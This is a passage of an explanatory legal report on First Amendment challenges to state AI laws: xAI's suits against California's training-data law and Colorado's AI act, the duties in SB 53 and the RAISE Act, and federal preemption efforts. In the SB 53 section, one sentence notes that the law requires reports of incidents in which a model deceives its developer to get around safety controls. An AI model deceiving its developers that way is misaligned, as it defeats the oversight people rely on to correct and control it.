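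SB 261 failed for a different reason. It would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their business strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the ruling, this compelled companies to make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state. Nguyen again applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

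Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part, and the panel decided only which claims were likely to succeed. The trial court must still decide whether it can separate the Scope 3 rule from the rest of SB 253. WilmerHale warns that if it cannot, California could also lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports.

### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

The main AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The law covers free systems as well as paid ones, reaches back to systems released since 2022, and has no exemption for small companies. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its 12 topics, which include:

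- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- the types of data and the number of data points;
- whether the datasets contain material protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they contain personal information;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

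xAI sued in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. Apart from its compelled-speech claim, it argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation. The law would "gut the AI industry", the company said, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he took strict scrutiny as the default, then found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models on the market. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out certain kinds of bias, and cited a legislative analysis that mentioned bias. Bernal noted that this passage came from a supporter's testimony, and that the statute doesn't require developers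 to disclose anything about bias.

Bernal was inclined to regard the required information as factual and uncontroversial, which would normally mean applying the *Zauderer* test. But that test was originally for misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was too far from that setting. He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead and concluded that it was too early to say whether California was requiring more disclosure than necessary.

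Commentators disagreed about how much the order settled. The headline of JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* overstates the result. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* more accurately describes the order as a finding that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a possibility of success is not enough for a preliminary injunction. He also criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), so the company could still win with better evidence about its own data.

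The order also has a weakness that could help xAI on appeal. Under *Central Hudson*, the government has to justify its law. If it was too early to say whether AB 2013 was broader than necessary, a judge could have counted that uncertainty against California rather than xAI.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California calls the summaries factual product disclosures and says that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer what limits the state's power to demand such information. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the trial court case in the meantime, and the law remains in force.

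*Sanchez*, decided nine days before the argument, should help California. Where a developer got its data is a fact about its own operations, and AB 2013 does not require the developer's opinion of it. The disclosures most open to challenge are those that depend on other people's rights. A developer that has copied billions of web pages may not know who owns each one, which makes this disclosure a little like Scope 3 reporting. But the developer chose to collect the pages, and it can truthfully say, without identifying every owner, that some of them contain copyrighted material.

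California's harder problem is how much detail to require. OpenAI's published summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A summary this general reveals little to competitors or customers, so California may struggle to show that requiring it directly advances the state's interest in informing customers. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument.

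### Safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, cover developers of the most powerful AI models. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the RAISE Act's requirements as similar. In June 2026, they treated the suit over AB 2013 as an early test for such transparency laws. Any prediction about SB 53 or the RAISE Act is therefore inferred from rulings on other laws.

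Naming data sources, as AB 2013 requires, is probably the easiest of these duties to defend, for the reasons given in *Sanchez*. Reporting incidents is probably the next easiest, because the reports mostly describe past events. For example, SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if someone dies or is injured as a result, which a developer can report without expressing an opinion. It also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would have to use more judgment to decide whether an incident meets that description.

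SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but after *NetChoice v. Bonta* the First Amendment will still apply to them. Confidentiality may even make the reports harder to classify as commercial speech, since a report that customers and investors never see cannot inform a transaction. xAI or another challenger could argue this, but judges would probably be reluctant to agree. Governments require confidential reports of workplace injuries, product defects and much else, and applying strict scrutiny would put many of those requirements in doubt.

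Safety frameworks are harder to classify. Smith accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, and a framework largely describes a company's policies. It also concerns the developer's own testing and security, whereas AB 587 concerned what other people may say. But AB 587 let a platform with no definition of hate speech simply say so, while SB 53 requires a large AI developer to write a framework that addresses the state's list of topics, including how the developer decides when a model has become capable of causing a catastrophe. A challenger would call this a compelled opinion on a contested question. California could reply that it can require developers to have safety procedures, just as it requires factories to have them, and that publishing the procedures adds little to that requirement.

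Several leading developers published frameworks before SB 53 required them to. This supports California's claim that the documents are an ordinary part of doing business. But it could count against the state under strict scrutiny, because Nguyen treated voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative in *Sanchez*.

Requirements to publish assessments of catastrophic risk look the most vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Like the climate reports under SB 261, these assessments involve predictions about uncertain events, and experts disagree widely about the risks of AI. The Ninth Circuit has blocked mandatory cancer warnings because of scientific disagreement. Those warnings made companies repeat the state's view, while SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions. But *NetChoice v. Bonta* suggests that this difference would not save the requirement, since the businesses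 in that case would also have given their own opinions.

California's best answer is that much of an assessment is factual. A developer that reports its model's score on a test of biological knowledge is describing a past event involving its own product. Its conclusion that the overall risk is low is a prediction. A court that objected only to the predictions could block the requirement to disclose them and leave the rest of SB 53 in force, including the requirement to report test results, if state law lets it separate the two.

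## What the lawsuits have changed in state AI regulation

Colorado repealed and replaced its main AI law five weeks after xAI challenged it under the First Amendment, before any judge had ruled on the claim. The lawsuit may not have caused the change, though the timing makes it look like de facto preemption. Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law almost from the day it passed, and a draft of the replacement existed before xAI sued.

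### What Colorado required and why xAI objected

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect residents from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. They had to explain to business customers how they tested for and reduced such discrimination, and publish a summary of how they managed the risk. If they discovered that a system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

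xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, mainly argued that the duty of care compelled speech. Suppose an employer asks xAI's chatbot Grok to rank job applicants, and Grok tends to rank older people lower. xAI argued that it would have to alter Grok's answers to match Colorado's views, and that *Moody* protects developers from such interference. The company also accused the state of viewpoint discrimination, because the law exempted efforts to widen an applicant pool to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

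NetChoice welcomed the suit and said every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments. xAI also argued that existing law was enough because civil-rights statutes already prohibit intentional discrimination. FIRE had made a similar argument about deepfakes.

These arguments are more persuasive for a chatbot's essay on racial justice than for a score that an employer uses to reject someone. A state can forbid employers to reject applicants because of their age, even though a rejection letter consists of words. xAI had a better claim against the disclosure duties, which would have required developers to describe their products in terms of a contested category that the state had defined, much as California's AB 587 required of platforms. xAI suggested that Colorado could instead test the models itself and publish the results.

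### The Justice Department's intervention and the pause in enforcement

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April under the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment under the law, rather than the First Amendment. It alleged that Colorado was making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination that promoted diversity.

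The federal government may have chosen an equal protection claim partly for procedural reasons. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join an equal protection case as of right if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance, but gives it no such right in a free-speech case. Judge Daniel Domenico admitted the government on that basis the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*.

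Three days later, a magistrate judge approved a pause the parties had jointly requested. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and its wording does not limit it to xAI.

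Weiser gave up little in the short term. According to the joint motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), he already planned not to write rules until the legislative session ended, and not to enforce the law until the rules were final. But he also gave up the chance to penalise violations from the paused period, even if the state later wins. xAI got that protection without showing that it was likely to win.

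### How much the suit caused

Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. Within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). In a special session in August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly only delayed the law, moving its starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 through *Senate Bill 25B-004*. Weiser called the law "really problematic", also in August 2025.

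Polis had also convened a policy group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) dates the group's draft replacement to 17 March, about three weeks before xAI sued. The bill legislators passed in May was virtually identical to that draft with one exception, according to News From The States. xAI's complaint therefore cannot have been the source of most of the new law. According to a Kiowa County Press headline, Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money" for the old law's defeat.

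The suit may have sped up the law's replacement. Earlier attempts at a compromise had failed. When xAI sued, the session had about a month left and nobody had introduced a bill. Legislators then passed the replacement in less than two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. A lawsuit backed by the Justice Department gave the old law's supporters another reason to compromise, but they faced the 30 June deadline anyway, and the governor's group had by then agreed on a text.

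Federal pressure could also have influenced the March draft, since President Trump had singled out Colorado's law in an executive order three months earlier. But neither the order nor the lawsuit explains the promises and delays of 2024 and 2025. Business lobbying and the doubts of Colorado officials explain most of the change, and only the pause in enforcement clearly resulted from the lawsuit.

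### How legislators redrafted

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The 2024 act concerned "consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems", whereas the title of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, refers to decisions. The new law omits the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

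The duties that remain in Colorado's AI law mostly concern notice and procedure. They apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A rejected loan applicant can ask for the personal data the tool used, correct mistakes in it and request a meaningful review by a human. Before 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

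These duties are easier to defend under the First Amendment, whatever the drafters' motives. A lender that tells an applicant it used software is stating a fact about its own operations, and a duty to have a person reconsider the application regulates the lender's conduct. Neither duty requires a developer to give an opinion on fairness.

Texas's 2025 AI law avoids some of the problems with Colorado's. It prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Polis's objection that Colorado's law punished results regardless of intent therefore does not apply to it, and neither does much of the Justice Department's equal protection argument. Texas legislators chose this wording before anyone had sued Colorado, so it is better evidence of what they and Texas businesses preferred than of any fear of the courts.

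The Colorado case is still open. EPIC, a privacy-rights group, thinks the rewrite may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* reports that observers expect xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agreed pause will prevent enforcement until the court rules on an injunction.

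### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump signed the order that singled out Colorado on 11 December 2025. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains his instructions to several agencies:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
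- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment".
- States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

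The attorney general created the Task Force in January 2026. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) repeats the three grounds in Trump's order for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". Free-speech claims would have to fit under the third. The federal government would struggle to sue a state over someone else's free speech, so it largely depends on companies like xAI to bring those claims.

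The campaign has produced few court filings. The Colorado intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force and that the Commerce Department's list, due on 11 March, was overdue that spring. In August the department also filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's nudification law, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. That filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance, reported by Fortune (2026), that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. An appeals court has since put the Minnesota law on hold.

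In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a proposal on AI output. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and it reasoned that a company may deceive its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological ends. It argued that the ban impliedly preempts any state law that forces a company to do this, because the two conflict. FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI law as an example, about seven weeks after Polis had signed its repeal.

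The weak point in the FTC's argument is its assumption that companies would adjust their systems secretly. A company that told customers how it had adjusted its system would not be deceiving them, so it could obey both the state and the FTC. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that companies do not deceive anyone merely by complying with state AI laws. Moriarty (2026) notes that the FTC's statement contains little argument for preemption, although Trump had ordered the agency to explain when preemption applies.

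The proposal has its own First Amendment problem. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, which is a judgment about viewpoints. Miller and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption share the concern about free speech.

### States have kept passing AI laws

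States have kept passing AI laws despite the lawsuits and the federal campaign. In 2025, 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. An Arkansas law settled who owns AI-generated content, a New York law made state agencies publish details of their automated decision tools, and North Dakota banned the use of AI-powered robots to stalk people. In 2026, Alabama, Indiana, Utah and Washington passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Minnesota passed its nudification ban the same year.

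Many of these measures neither restrict nor compel speech, so First Amendment suits never threatened them much. The totals also leave out bills that legislators weakened or never introduced, which is where deterrence would appear. But legislators may have held back for reasons other than lawsuits. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), for example, describes direct political pressure from the White House on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

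### How a preemption statute would differ

A federal statute could free every developer from a state law at once, but a free-speech injunction often protects only the party that sued. The main reason is the rule in *Trump v. CASA*, a birthright citizenship case, that an injunction can be no broader than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief. Some broad orders still meet that test. For example, an order to stop a factory from polluting a river helps everyone downstream, because nobody can clean only the plaintiff's water. But California can easily excuse one developer from a disclosure mandate and enforce it against the rest.

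Suits by trade associations reduce this difference, and *CASA* also left class actions available. States have sometimes chosen to extend relief beyond the plaintiffs. California did so with its promise about AB 2655, and Weiser agreed to a pause that is not limited to xAI. Small developers and satirists not covered by such arrangements are still subject to the law and have, at best, a favourable precedent to cite.

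Congress could also preempt rules that the First Amendment hardly affects. A court would probably treat an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation as conduct rather than speech, even if software recommended the refusal. States can set conditions for the AI systems they buy, provided they do not use the contract to control what the seller says elsewhere. They can also enforce laws that don't mention AI. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, though it can matter in liability cases based on a chatbot's words, as in *Garcia*.

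Congress can also replace a state rule with a federal one. A bipartisan House draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. An injunction against SB 53 would put nothing in its place. The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025 also offered no substitute, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. If passed, it would have left a much larger gap than any court order so far.

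Supporters of the lawsuits have a reason to reject the comparison, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If FIRE is right that a blanket labelling rule for AI images is unconstitutional, a federal version would be too.

The First Amendment arguments against state disclosure laws also create a problem for supporters of a single federal disclosure standard. The Institute for Law & AI calls California's training-data law modest and warns that xAI's arguments against it could also work against future federal transparency rules. The catastrophic-risk reports in the House draft resemble the SB 53 assessments that look most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In his order, Trump criticizes state laws for compelling disclosure but also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider compelling it nationally.

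xAI's proposed alternative for Colorado, that the government test the models itself, would be even easier to use against Congress, because federal agencies have far more money and expertise for testing than a state attorney general does. Other developers seem less eager for this fight. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue over California's training-data law and had already posted their summaries, the Institute for Law & AI notes. Many states would accept federal rules too: in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, including Minnesota's Keith Ellison, asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).
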